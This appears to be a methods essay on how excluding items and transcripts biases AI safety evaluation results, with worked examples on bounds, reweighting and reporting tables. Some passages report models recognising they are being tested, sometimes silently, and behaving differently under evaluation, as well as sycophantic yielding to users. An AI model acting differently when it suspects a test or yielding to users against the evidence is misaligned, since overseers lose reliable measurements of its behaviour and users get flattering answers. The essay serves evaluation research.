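A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. A rule that dropped only transcripts showing belief would keep more of them, but it would depend on how a judge read sentences such as "this might be a test environment, but I should treat it as real".

More data would narrow the interval but would not make the remaining transcripts representative. One reason is that models may recognise tests without saying so. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Suppose a model recognises the test in 900 of 1,000 runs and mentions it in 800 of those. Dropping the 800 leaves 200 transcripts, and the model recognised the test in half of them.

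The remaining transcripts may also come from different scenarios. A dramatic scenario, in which a model finds evidence of a crime and has a convenient way to act on it, looks more like a test than a routine request to fix some code. In the following example, suspicion has no effect on behaviour at all:

| Scenario | Runs | Misbehaviour | Runs that mention a test | Runs left | Expected misbehaviour in those |
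|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 700 | 2% | 95% | 35 | 0.7 |
| Routine | 300 | 12% | 30% | 210 | 25.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 75.5% | 245 | 25.9 |

The rate is 5% over all runs and 10.6% (25.9 out of 245) over the remaining runs. It roughly doubles only because most of the dramatic scenarios are gone, but a researcher might easily conclude that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

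### Suspicion can move a rate in either direction

The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to the model's system card, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. If that were always so, dropping transcripts in which the model suspected a test would at least shift the measured rate in a known direction.

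But a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

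The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain part of the gap. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The overall success rate was 46.1%, so dropping the first group of runs would lower it and dropping the second would raise it. The effect of dropping both depends on how common each was.

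These figures don't prove that the guesses caused the difference, because some of the harder scenarios may also have been easier to misread. Hsu and Arnesen also matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its rates were too low.

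The six models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs. Dropping those runs would keep 43% of the runs for one model and 16% for another, and the remaining runs would probably not come from the same scenarios. The models also mentioned being in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. A set of transcripts with no such mentions therefore still differs from real use in how often models mention being in a test, which is the difference the rule was supposed to correct.

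### Making tests harder to recognise

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by building tests that models rarely recognise as tests, so that they have few transcripts to drop. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, began with real coding sessions from public software projects. They cut each session partway through and, from that point, had a second model play the user and supply the results of the agent's actions. In one scenario, the agent's password fails while a colleague's is in a nearby file. Judges scored only what the agent did after the cut.

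In 900 such tests of three models, no agent stated that it was in a test, and only five seemed unsure. The same check flagged one of 100 real sessions. A judge also compared transcripts with other real sessions. It picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, about as often as the real sessions they came from (43%). It picked scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

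Excluding the five flagged transcripts would change the overall rate by at most about half a percentage point, even if all five had shown the behaviour. Silent recognition is still possible, though the realism results make it less likely here than in an invented scenario.

This method also filters by behaviour, at an earlier point. Lim and Neo removed sessions in which the original agent had already misbehaved, to avoid confusing old misbehaviour with new. If such sessions tend to involve frustrating tasks or careless users, the remaining ones may give an agent fewer occasions to overstep than real work does.

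OpenAI used a similar approach with its own data in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which reports that models mentioned being evaluated about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal that a situation is artificial, and that newer models are better at noticing them. A test that needs almost no exclusions today may therefore need many for the next generation of models.

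## Bounding and correcting a rate when items are missing

The rate among dropped items is usually unknown, but it can't be lower than 0% or higher than 100%. This alone limits how far the full-set rate can be from the kept-set rate. If c is the coverage and r is the kept-set rate, then

c × r ≤ full-set rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

The lower bound is the rate if the model showed the behaviour on none of the dropped items, and the upper bound is the rate if it showed the behaviour on all of them.

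### Worst-case bounds

When an analyst removes model A's 200 borderline items, coverage is 80% and the kept-set rate is 10%. The full-set rate must then be between 8% and 28%. The actual rate, 18%, happens to be the midpoint. The bounds are 20 points apart, which equals the share of items dropped, and a larger test with the same filter would not narrow that gap. If the 1,000 planned items are themselves a sample of possible questions, sampling error widens the range to about 6% to 31%.

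The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers should accept a wide range if that is all the data support. Most researchers instead assume that missing outcomes resemble observed ones, which turns the range into a single number. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

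Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. An analyst who knows that models yield more often on borderline items might assume that model A yielded on between 10% and 60% of the dropped items. The full-set rate would then be between 10% and 20%. A reader who rejects the 60% limit can replace it and recalculate the upper bound.

Surviving transcripts can also help tighten the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) does this for services where a customer's rating is missing but the chat remains, using language models to extract information from the chat. An evaluator could try the same when a judge gave no label, though the gain would depend on how closely the extracted information tracks the missing label.

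Some replies have no single right label. For these, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) calculates the range of results across every defensible labelling. Suppose a model clearly yields in 100 of 1,000 replies and clearly holds firm in 600, while careful readers could label the other 300 either way. The sycophancy rate is then between 10% and 40%, depending on what counts as yielding.

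### Comparing two models

The bounds on the difference between two models' rates are wider than the bounds on either model's rate alone. The lowest possible difference is model A's lowest possible rate minus model B's highest, and the highest possible difference is model A's highest possible rate minus model B's lowest.

| | Kept-set rate | Lowest full-set rate | Highest full-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|
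| Model A (80% coverage) | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Model B (94% coverage) | 15% | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| A minus B | −5 points | −12.1 points | +13.9 points |

The bounds on the difference are 26 points apart, the sum of the two missing shares (20% and 6%), so either model could be the more sycophantic. Even if both models lost the same items, the losses would not cancel, because one model may have yielded on a lost item while the other held firm. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing only items with valid results for both models, as *JudgeSense* did with its common support, but the result then describes only those items.

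When few items are missing, worst-case bounds can still show which of two models has the higher rate. If each model loses 2% of its items and their rates on the kept items differ by more than about 2 points, the model with the higher rate on the kept items must also have the higher rate on the full set.

### How 7% of replies affected AMEL's result

Temkit calculated worst-case results for AMEL, the study of how earlier verdicts change a model's next one. Of 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) contained no readable "yes" or "no". Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 produced about two thirds of these, often with conditional answers such as "This depends on ...". The unreadable share was 9.7% when models judged an item alone and 6.3% to 7.4% after earlier verdicts.

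For each item, Temkit took the share of replies that gave a target verdict after earlier verdicts and subtracted the share that gave it when the model judged the item alone. The average difference was −5.4 percentage points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the differences gives the headline effect of −0.17. The paper is inconsistent about whether a negative value means that models moved towards or away from the earlier verdicts, but this doesn't affect the bounds.

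Temkit then filled in every unreadable reply in two opposite ways:

- One imputation assigned the target verdict to unreadable replies from models judging an item alone, and the opposite verdict to those given after earlier verdicts. This makes the difference as negative as possible.
- The other imputation reversed both assignments, which makes the difference as positive as possible.

The effect was −0.32 at one extreme and −0.025 at the other. The paper attributes −0.025 to the first imputation, but that imputation makes a negative average more negative, so it must produce the larger effect. The paper appears to have swapped the two descriptions, which doesn't change the range.

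A loss of 7% matters this much because the effect is a small difference between two shares, and both shares have missing replies. Suppose a model judges an item ten times alone and ten times after earlier verdicts, and one reply in each set is unreadable. If five of the nine readable replies in each set are "yes", the measured difference is zero. If the analyst then counts one missing reply as "yes" and the other as "no", the shares become 60% and 50%. The difference is now 10 points, and its direction depends on which missing reply was counted as "yes".

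Across the study, about 10% of replies were missing on one side of the comparison and 7% on the other, so the upper and lower bounds could be up to 17 points apart, three times the measured shift. The reported range is somewhat narrower than that. Filling in replies probably also increased the standard deviation, and both the headline figure and the bounds leave out any combination of model, item and condition with no readable replies.

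The missing replies create much more uncertainty than sampling does. The 95% confidence interval for the headline effect runs from −0.21 to −0.13, a width of 0.08, while the worst-case range is almost 0.3 wide. The effect is negative throughout that range, but if it were −0.025, a confidence interval 0.08 wide would include zero.

Temkit reasonably considers both extremes implausible, since every unreadable reply would have to favour the same conclusion. The headline effect of −0.17 is close to the midpoint of the range. But the replies may not be missing at random, because models probably give conditional answers more often on borderline items, where AMEL found the largest shifts. Leaving out Opus 4.6 did not change the headline effect, but Qwen3 30B had even more unreadable replies.

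Worst-case bounds for missing replies also assume that the software read the other replies correctly. An earlier version of Temkit's software recognised "no" more readily than "yes". The corrected version reclassified 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes", among other changes, and the effect measured on an earlier version of the data moved from −0.14 to −0.17.

### Two less demanding checks

Huang and Zhang also excluded invalid replies from their sycophancy rates. They then assigned all the invalid replies to one side wherever the share of invalid replies under a user's objection differed from the share in the matched control by more than 2 percentage points. Their main effects for yes/no and two-option answers kept the same sign, though the paper doesn't report how much the effects changed in size.

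This check seems milder than Temkit's, if "one side" means the same side in both conditions. Suppose 10% of replies are invalid in each condition, and the flip rates among valid replies are 30% with the objection and 10% in the control. Counting all invalid replies as flips gives 37% and 19%, so the effect falls only from 20 points to 18. Counting them as flips only in the control gives 27% and 19%, so the effect falls to 8 points.

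If the two conditions have different invalid rates, the objection itself may be causing losses. Equal rates don't rule this out, because the conditions could lose different items in equal numbers.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, varied many analysis choices at once. They asked 20 models to choose between two legitimate options in 225 situations involving cultural values, then tested whether the models' ranking changed with the topic, the role assigned to the model, the language or the sampling temperature. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

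The analysis had 48 variants, which differed in how they handled missing answers, a duplicated question, averages and questions with few valid answers. Filling in missing answers with the most common answer to the same question changed W by at most 0.0051.

That result mostly rules out harm from occasional glitches. The models ran at a temperature of 0 and usually gave the same answer in nearly all of their 30 or 50 attempts at a question, so one more copy of that answer could hardly change a score.

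This method also couldn't fill in every missing answer. In the English test, 2,658 of 148,500 answers were missing, and Didenko and colleagues filled in 1,518. The remaining 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no valid answer in any of 30 attempts, so there was no usual answer to copy. Three models had 11 such questions each, so the worst-case bounds on each model's overall score are about 5 points apart. That range could matter for closely ranked models, but none of the 48 variants tested its effect.

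### Reweighting the items that remain

An analyst who wants a single estimate instead of a range has to assume something about the dropped items. Suppose the judge labels all 800 of model A's firm items but only 50 of its 200 borderline ones. Model A yields on 80 of the firm items and, if the 50 are typical of the borderline items, on 25 of those. The naive rate is 105 out of 850, or 12.4%, because borderline items make up 20% of the test items but only 6% of the labelled items.

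*Reweighting* corrects the mix. Each labelled borderline item stands for four planned ones, so the analyst gives it a weight of four, and each firm item keeps a weight of one:

(80 + 4 × 25) / (800 + 4 × 50) = 180 / 1,000 = 18%

An item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of receiving a label, and that chance is 1/4 for the borderline items here. The result averages 18% across random samples. A different random 50 would contain a few more or fewer yielding replies, but the result would usually be within about 2.4 points of 18%. The worst-case bounds for the same data are 10.5% and 25.5%.

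The correction fails if the 50 labelled items are not typical of the other 150. Suppose the judge mostly labels borderline replies in which the model holds firm, so only 10 of the 50 show yielding. The weighted rate is then (80 + 40) / 1,000, or 12%, which is still 6 points too low. The analyst would see a 20% yielding rate among borderline items and have no reason to doubt it.

### Labelling a random sample of the dropped items

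The analyst can make the weights valid by labelling a random sample of the dropped items. Medical researchers call this *double sampling*. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) describes following up some of the patients whose outcomes are missing, for example by telephoning them or reading their charts. In a model evaluation, a person could read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge refused to label.

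This works even when the original loss depended on the outcome. In the earlier example, a model yields on 160 of 1,000 items and the judge declines to label 80 of those. The rate among the kept items is 8.7%, and the worst-case bounds are 8% and 16%.

Now a person labels a random 20 of the 80 dropped items and finds that the model yielded in all 20. Each labelled item stands for four dropped ones, so the estimate is (80 + 4 × 20) / 1,000, or 16%. Allowing for chance in the choice of 20, the analyst can be 95% confident that the full-set rate is at least 15%. Labelling these 20 items removes most of the uncertainty, while labelling 20 more of the kind the judge already accepts would have removed almost none.

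Some sampled items may be impossible to label, and if the analyst replaces them with easier ones, the original bias returns. If 20% of items are missing and a person can't label one fifth of the sample, a gap of about 4 percentage points remains between the bounds (0.2 × 0.2). If the person doesn't apply the judge's definition of yielding, the estimate will combine two different measures. Double sampling also can't supply an outcome that never existed, such as the answer a model would have given if it hadn't refused.

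### Combining weights with predictions

Another correction is to predict the missing outcomes from recorded features such as topic, length and firmness. The *doubly robust* estimator combines these predictions with weights. For each item, let m be the predicted chance that the model yielded and q the estimated chance that the item received a label. As before, Y is 1 if the model yielded, R is 1 if the item has a label, and both are otherwise 0. The estimate is the average over all planned items of

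m + R × (Y − m) / q

The first term uses the prediction for every item. The second measures the prediction errors on the labelled items and weights them to represent the unlabelled items. If either the predictions or the chances of items being labelled are right, the estimate is right on average, apart from errors that shrink as the data grow.

In the example with 50 labelled borderline items, the true yielding rate on borderline items is 50%, and the true chance of a label is 25%.

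| Predicted yielding rate, borderline items | Assumed chance of a label | Estimated yields among 200 borderline items | Estimated full-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (right) | 25% (right) | 100 | 18% |
| 20% (wrong) | 25% (right) | 40 + 15 × 4 = 100 | 18% |
| 50% (right) | 50% (wrong) | 100 + 0 × 2 = 100 | 18% |
| 20% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 40 + 15 × 2 = 70 | 15% |

In the second row, the predictions imply 10 yields among the 50 labelled items, but the analyst observes 25. The 15 extra yields, each weighted by four, make up the shortfall. In the last row, the weight is too small for the extra yields to make up the shortfall.

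*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory behind this method to human annotations that come in groups, such as ratings by the same user or of messages in the same conversation. Messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so ten ratings from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate conversations. If 1,000 ratings come from 100 conversations of ten messages each, and ratings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, they are about as informative as 270 independent ratings.

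Zeng and colleagues keep the same estimator but calculate its uncertainty differently. They add up the contributions within each conversation and measure how much these totals vary, so that related messages don't count as independent evidence. They also allow the chance of a rating to depend on the conversation so far, since a frustrated user may stop giving feedback.

They tested the method on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees in the OpenAssistant collection, which people had rated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the ratings according to rules based on recorded features, then tried to recover the known averages. Confidence intervals that ignored the missing ratings did not include the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer to them, but for humour the doubly robust interval included the true average only when it allowed for dependence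 between messages in the same conversation.

Zeng and colleagues designed the missingness in their test to depend only on recorded features, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It can't show whether missingness also depends only on recorded features with real users or judges. If a judge declines to label replies because of something no feature captures, the predictions and the weights can both be wrong, as in the last row of the table. Zeng and colleagues suggest calculating how strong such an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

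The method also needs every kind of item to have some chance of being labelled, and it becomes unstable when that chance is close to zero. If the judge labels only two of model A's 200 borderline items, each has a weight of 100. The weighted rate is then 8%, 18% or 28%, depending on whether the model yielded on none, one or both. These values are the bottom, middle and top of the original worst-case range, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

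If the judge labels no borderline items, weighting cannot correct for their absence. A prediction model trained only on firm items would probably predict a 10% yielding rate for the borderline ones too, so its corrected estimate would still be the biased 10%. An analyst can instead report worst-case bounds, label some of the dropped items, or limit the claim to firm items.

### How few votes can change the top rank

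A different kind of test measures how few items someone would have to remove from the existing data to change the conclusion. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. These leaderboards score each model on its wins and losses, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring model is to beat the other.

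Trying every possible set of removed votes would take too long, so the study estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated all the scores. Because of this recalculation, any change of rank it reports is certain. But the search is approximate, so it can miss a small set of votes whose removal would have changed the ranking.

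Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed Chatbot Arena's top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. MT-Bench's top model changed from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 only after the researchers removed 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). They suggest that MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully designed questions made its ranking more stable. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

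These data date from the GPT-4 era. The top two models had nearly equal scores, and Huang and colleagues chose the most damaging votes on purpose. Losing two votes at random would almost certainly have left the order unchanged. Their finding is more relevant to deliberate filtering, because an analyst who removes a few votes that look like mistakes could change the winner without intending to.

The same calculation is easy for a behaviour rate. On the full set, model A yields on 180 of 1,000 items and model B on 171. Removing 11 of model A's yielding replies would lower its rate to 17.09% (169 of 989), just below model B's 17.10%. Model A's coverage would still be 98.9%.

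## What an evaluation report must state to reveal the bias

A reader can calculate worst-case bounds for a published rate, or check a correction to it, only by knowing how many items are missing and why. Six disclosures cover most of what a reader needs:

| What to report | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| The number of items at every stage, from planned to scored | How far the full-set rate could be from the published one |
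| The reason for each loss, split by model and condition | Whether a difference between rates could come from unequal losses |
| Each exclusion rule, and when the team fixed it | Whether the team could have chosen the rule for its effect on the result |
| The rate before and after each filter | Which way the filter moved the rate, and how far |
| Results by confidence band, with the number of items in each | Whether one model yields more often only because it is unsure more often |
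| A record for every item, including dropped ones | Whether two models or conditions lost the same items |

### The flow diagram of clinical trials

Medical researchers have long reported participant counts at each stage of a trial. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that follows participants through enrolment, allocation to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. For each group, researchers give the number of people who were assigned to it, received the treatment and entered the main analysis. They also list losses and exclusions after assignment, with reasons, because people excluded at that stage are unlikely to be representative of all participants (*Reporting of participant flow diagrams in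 published reports of randomized trials*). Items added in 2025 cover who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data.

Most of the diagram also applies to model evaluation, with models or conditions in place of treatment groups. Trials screen people for eligibility before assigning them, so every group passes the same screen, but many evaluation filters depend on the model's own answers, such as whether its first answer was right. Such a filter leaves each model with a different set of items, so a report should count the items it removes among each model's losses.

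Unlike most trials, evaluations can give every model the same items and repeat failed runs. Because the items are shared, a report can state how many were lost for one model only and how many for several. The diagram also needs an extra box for runs that the team replaced.

Some evidence suggests that checklists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that 25 of 27 CONSORT items were reported more completely in journals that endorse the checklist. They add that this doesn't prove cause and effect. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse the checklist.

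### Accounting for every run

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, come close to a CONSORT diagram for AI agents. Their benchmark asks coding agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. In its first version, they scored three runs per task for each of eight agents, or 768 runs, and also accounted for 427 runs that they did not score:

| Reason a run has no score | Runs |
|---|---|
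| The connection to the model failed after every retry | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run or caused an error | 126 |
| The run ended with an unexplained error | 4 |
| The scoring program failed or returned no result | 4 |
| The run was valid, but three more recent ones existed | 65 |
| A continuation of the same run replaced it | 13 |

More than a third of the 1,195 runs have no score, but coverage is 100% because another run filled each gap. A report that gave only the coverage figure would not have shown any of these replacements.

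Liu and colleagues kept the three most recent valid runs for each task, whatever their scores, so they could not pick the best ones. They also disclose a weakness in the replacements, which is that a continued run got a fresh eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 continued runs, 10 took more than eight hours in total.

Scores did affect the next step, because the main results for these agents use the run with the median score on each task. Liu and colleagues also published the scores from all three rounds, so readers can check how much this mattered. GLM-5.2 has a reported score of 19.9% and a three-round average of 17.8%. Hy3 has a reported score of 9.8% and an average of 11.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks seventh of the eight agents by reported score but fifth by average.

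The second version of the benchmark has a simpler rule. Each agent runs once per task, and if the infrastructure fails, a replacement run chosen in advance counts regardless of its result. Liu and colleagues plan to release every run, including the failed and replaced ones.

When a lost run is hard to classify, Liu and colleagues also report the main result both ways, with the run counted as a failure and with its task excluded. The provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks. Opus scores 59.4% if those runs count as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the table with 67.4%. Liu and colleagues calculate that Opus would score 65.2% if Sonnet's runs replaced the three stopped ones, which implies that Sonnet scored about 68% on the other 29 tasks. Sonnet's lead is therefore 8 points when the stopped runs count as failures but only about 2.4 points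 on the other 29 tasks, so the stopped runs account for most of it.

### Why pooled coverage is not enough

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before doing something consequential, such as issuing a refund. It reports coverage as scored runs out of planned runs, which was 100% in the main evaluation and 2,062 out of 2,073 in a set of additional experiments that mostly withheld or altered evidence. Each of three models was missing between two and five runs in the additional experiments, and these losses are too small and too even to affect the results much.

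Another experiment lost more data. Agents judged whether an action should go ahead, either with the evidence supplied or after looking it up themselves, and 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs (90%) received a score. The breakdown by model shows that 184 of the 194 missing runs came from Qwen3.8, which had only 54% coverage, compared with over 99% for the other models combined. Lin and colleagues published Qwen3.8's coverage but withheld its accuracy.

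They also counted unreadable answers as wrong and reported how many there were in some of the more lopsided comparisons. When GLM-5.2 ran in the Inspect software, it was right in 73.7% of cases with the evidence supplied and 83.8% when it had to look the evidence up. However, 23 of its 99 answers were unreadable with the evidence supplied, compared with only one when it had to look the evidence up. Among readable answers, its accuracy was 96% with the evidence supplied and 85% when it had to look the evidence up, so the direction of the difference depends on how the unreadable answers are counted. A reader with only the first two accuracy figures could not have known this.

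A report also needs a record of which items were dropped in each condition, because counts by condition don't show whether the same items were lost. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how models revise their decisions, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave valid answers on 224, 221 and 226 of 250 items in three conditions. Three other models given the same number of items gave 249 or 250 valid answers in each condition. Gemini's losses are nearly equal across conditions, but the first two conditions could have anywhere from 195 to 221 valid items in common.

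### When the team fixed the rule

A team that chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the results can choose one that removes inconvenient items, even unintentionally. Stating the rule and when it was chosen lets readers judge that risk. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, fixes its rules before any model runs. The team counts refusals imposed by a model's provider as refusals and does not rerun them. Replies that are still empty or cut off after the permitted retries don't count towards the stereotyping score. If the team later withdraws an item or departs from the plan, it must publicly report the change and its effect.

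Reruns need a rule too, because a team could otherwise keep trying until it gets a result it likes. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of 15 planned combinations of method and program had failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote in their public log that they would record the result as missing if that attempt also failed. It did, and they left the result blank. Setting the limit before the first attempt would have been better, but readers can at least see from the log when the researchers set it.

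Fixing a filtering rule in advance stops a team from choosing it for its effect on the measured rate, but the rule can still bias that rate. So readers also need the rates for both the items the filter kept and the items it dropped.

### Rates on both sides of a filter

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of factual recall, lets readers see how checking its questions for flaws affected the findings. Two researchers checked 690 questions without looking at how models had answered them, and 457 passed. The team kept the failed questions in its records. For a separate panel of six hosted models, it compared results on 208 questions that passed with results on 92 that failed.

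The study also gives the pass rate for each source of questions. Only 43% of PopQA questions passed, compared with 84% of those from NQ-Open. PopQA's share of the questions therefore fell from 32% to 21%, which could change an average even if the flawed questions were no harder than the others.

For sycophancy, Huang and Zhang propose a reporting profile to accompany any flip rate:

- the kind of pressure the user applied
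- the format in which the model answered again
- the flip rate in a matched control
- the effect at each level of certainty, with the number of items at that level
- the direction of the flips, where a right answer exists

A report must also state which kind of pressure the researchers applied, because models respond very differently to different kinds. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated an opposing opinion but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less for the opinion (13.1 points) than for the dispute (21.7). If a table gives only one "sycophancy rate" per model, readers can't tell which kind of pressure it refers to.

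The profile has no entry for refusals, unreadable replies or missing labels, so it needs a count of losses beside it.

### A specimen table

Suppose a team tests two models for sycophancy and publishes rates of 8% for model C and 10% for model D. A table like this one would fit beneath the headline result:

| | Model C | Model D | Rule fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned items | 1,000 | 1,000 | Before the run |
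| Dropped: annotators disagreed | 100 | 100 | Before the run |
| Lost: model refused after the objection | 10 | 90 | |
| Lost: judge gave no label | 10 | 10 | |
| Labelled items | 880 | 800 | |
| Yielded, out of labelled items | 176 (20%) | 96 (12%) | |
| Dropped: model was unsure of its first answer | 280 | 40 | After first results |
| Items in the published rate | 600 | 760 | |
| Yielded, out of those items | 48 (8%) | 76 (10%) | |
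| For comparison: refusals in the matched control | 9 | 11 | |

The table shows that the last filter reverses the ranking. Before it, model C yielded on 20% of items and model D on 12%. By subtraction, C yielded on 128 of the 280 items the filter removed (46%), and D on 20 of 40 (50%). So C yields slightly less often than D both when sure and when unsure, but it is unsure seven times as often. The last column shows that the team chose this filter after seeing results. This is a reason to give the unfiltered rates at least as much weight as the filtered ones, though it isn't evidence of bad faith.

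The refusals create a second problem. Model D refused on 90 items after the objection but only 11 in the control, so the objection probably caused most of those refusals. If refusals count as yielding, each model yielded on 186 of the 900 items that annotators agreed on, and the difference between 20% and 12% disappears. Someone would therefore have to read D's refusals to determine whether it is less sycophantic than C.

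The table can't show how either model would behave on the 100 disputed items, so these rates apply only to questions on which annotators agree.

### What current checklists ask for

Guidance on reporting AI evaluations covers parts of this list. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering exclusion criteria in advance and preparing a CONSORT flow diagram, but it applies to randomised trials, not ordinary model tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, proposes Fairness Cards that include a field for refusals. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, AI companies should state whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results.

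Government AI institutes have also issued joint advice, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They treat the choice of items as part of an evaluation's protocol, and advise evaluators who adjust the protocol between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would cover a filter added halfway through. But the advice is mainly for capability tests and excludes behavioural tests, such as those for sycophancy.

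No published survey seems to have measured how often papers or system cards report their exclusions. The closest is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which analyses public evaluation records covering about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum reply length was missing for 95.6%, so a reader usually can't tell whether the limit might have cut answers off. No benchmark's record linked to a plan registered in advance.

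These figures describe what public databases contain, and some of the missing details may be in the original papers. Where a developer and an outside group both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside group's records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developer's contained none. Reports that omit the length limit probably don't account thoroughly for lost items either, but nobody appears to have counted how many do.

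### Objections to releasing item records

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish results for individual items, including the item's text, the model's reply, the score and the test conditions. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, for such data. Their main concern is whether tests measure what they are supposed to. For example, if models that do well on the rest of a test tend to fail a particular item, its answer key may be wrong, and an overall score can't reveal that. For research on missing items, the records would also have to include unscored items and the reason each has no score. Otherwise the repository would omit the same items as the published rate.

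One objection to publishing questions is that they end up in training data, and future models then score well because they have seen the answers. The government institutes advise keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Jiang and colleagues reply, correctly, that item-level results also make contamination easier to detect, but detection does little to fix a test whose questions have already leaked.

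A team can avoid most of the conflict by publishing everything except the text. Each record would have an identifier, the topic, the model, the condition, the outcome and the reason for any exclusion. It could also include a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which lets someone who later sees the text confirm that it hasn't changed. *Knowledge After Collapse* keeps case identifiers, hashes of replies and exclusion reasons in its records. With such records, outsiders could recalculate every rate in the specimen table and check which items two models have in common. They would need the text to judge whether a "refusal" really was one, so the team could show it to a few outside reviewers who agree not to share it.

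The same approach works for hazardous material. A report on whether models give in to users who press for help with a poison shouldn't include the conversations in which a model gave in. It can still state how many of each model's conversations the judge declined to label, with topic labels too broad to reveal a weakness.

The full account of exclusions can go in an appendix or data file. Probably few people read long accounts, and policymakers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues wanted short, clear conclusions. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) has a register with one row for each exclusion, which records what happened and what the researchers did about it. In one case, two copies of a program wrote to the same folder and produced conflicting readings, so the researchers discarded the run of 385 attempts, archived it separately and repeated it.

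Some readers see only the abstract, so a team can put the most important counts in the sentence that gives the result. In the invented example, it could write, "Model C yielded on 8% of the 600 items (out of 1,000) on which it was sure of its answer, and on 20% of all 880 labelled items."
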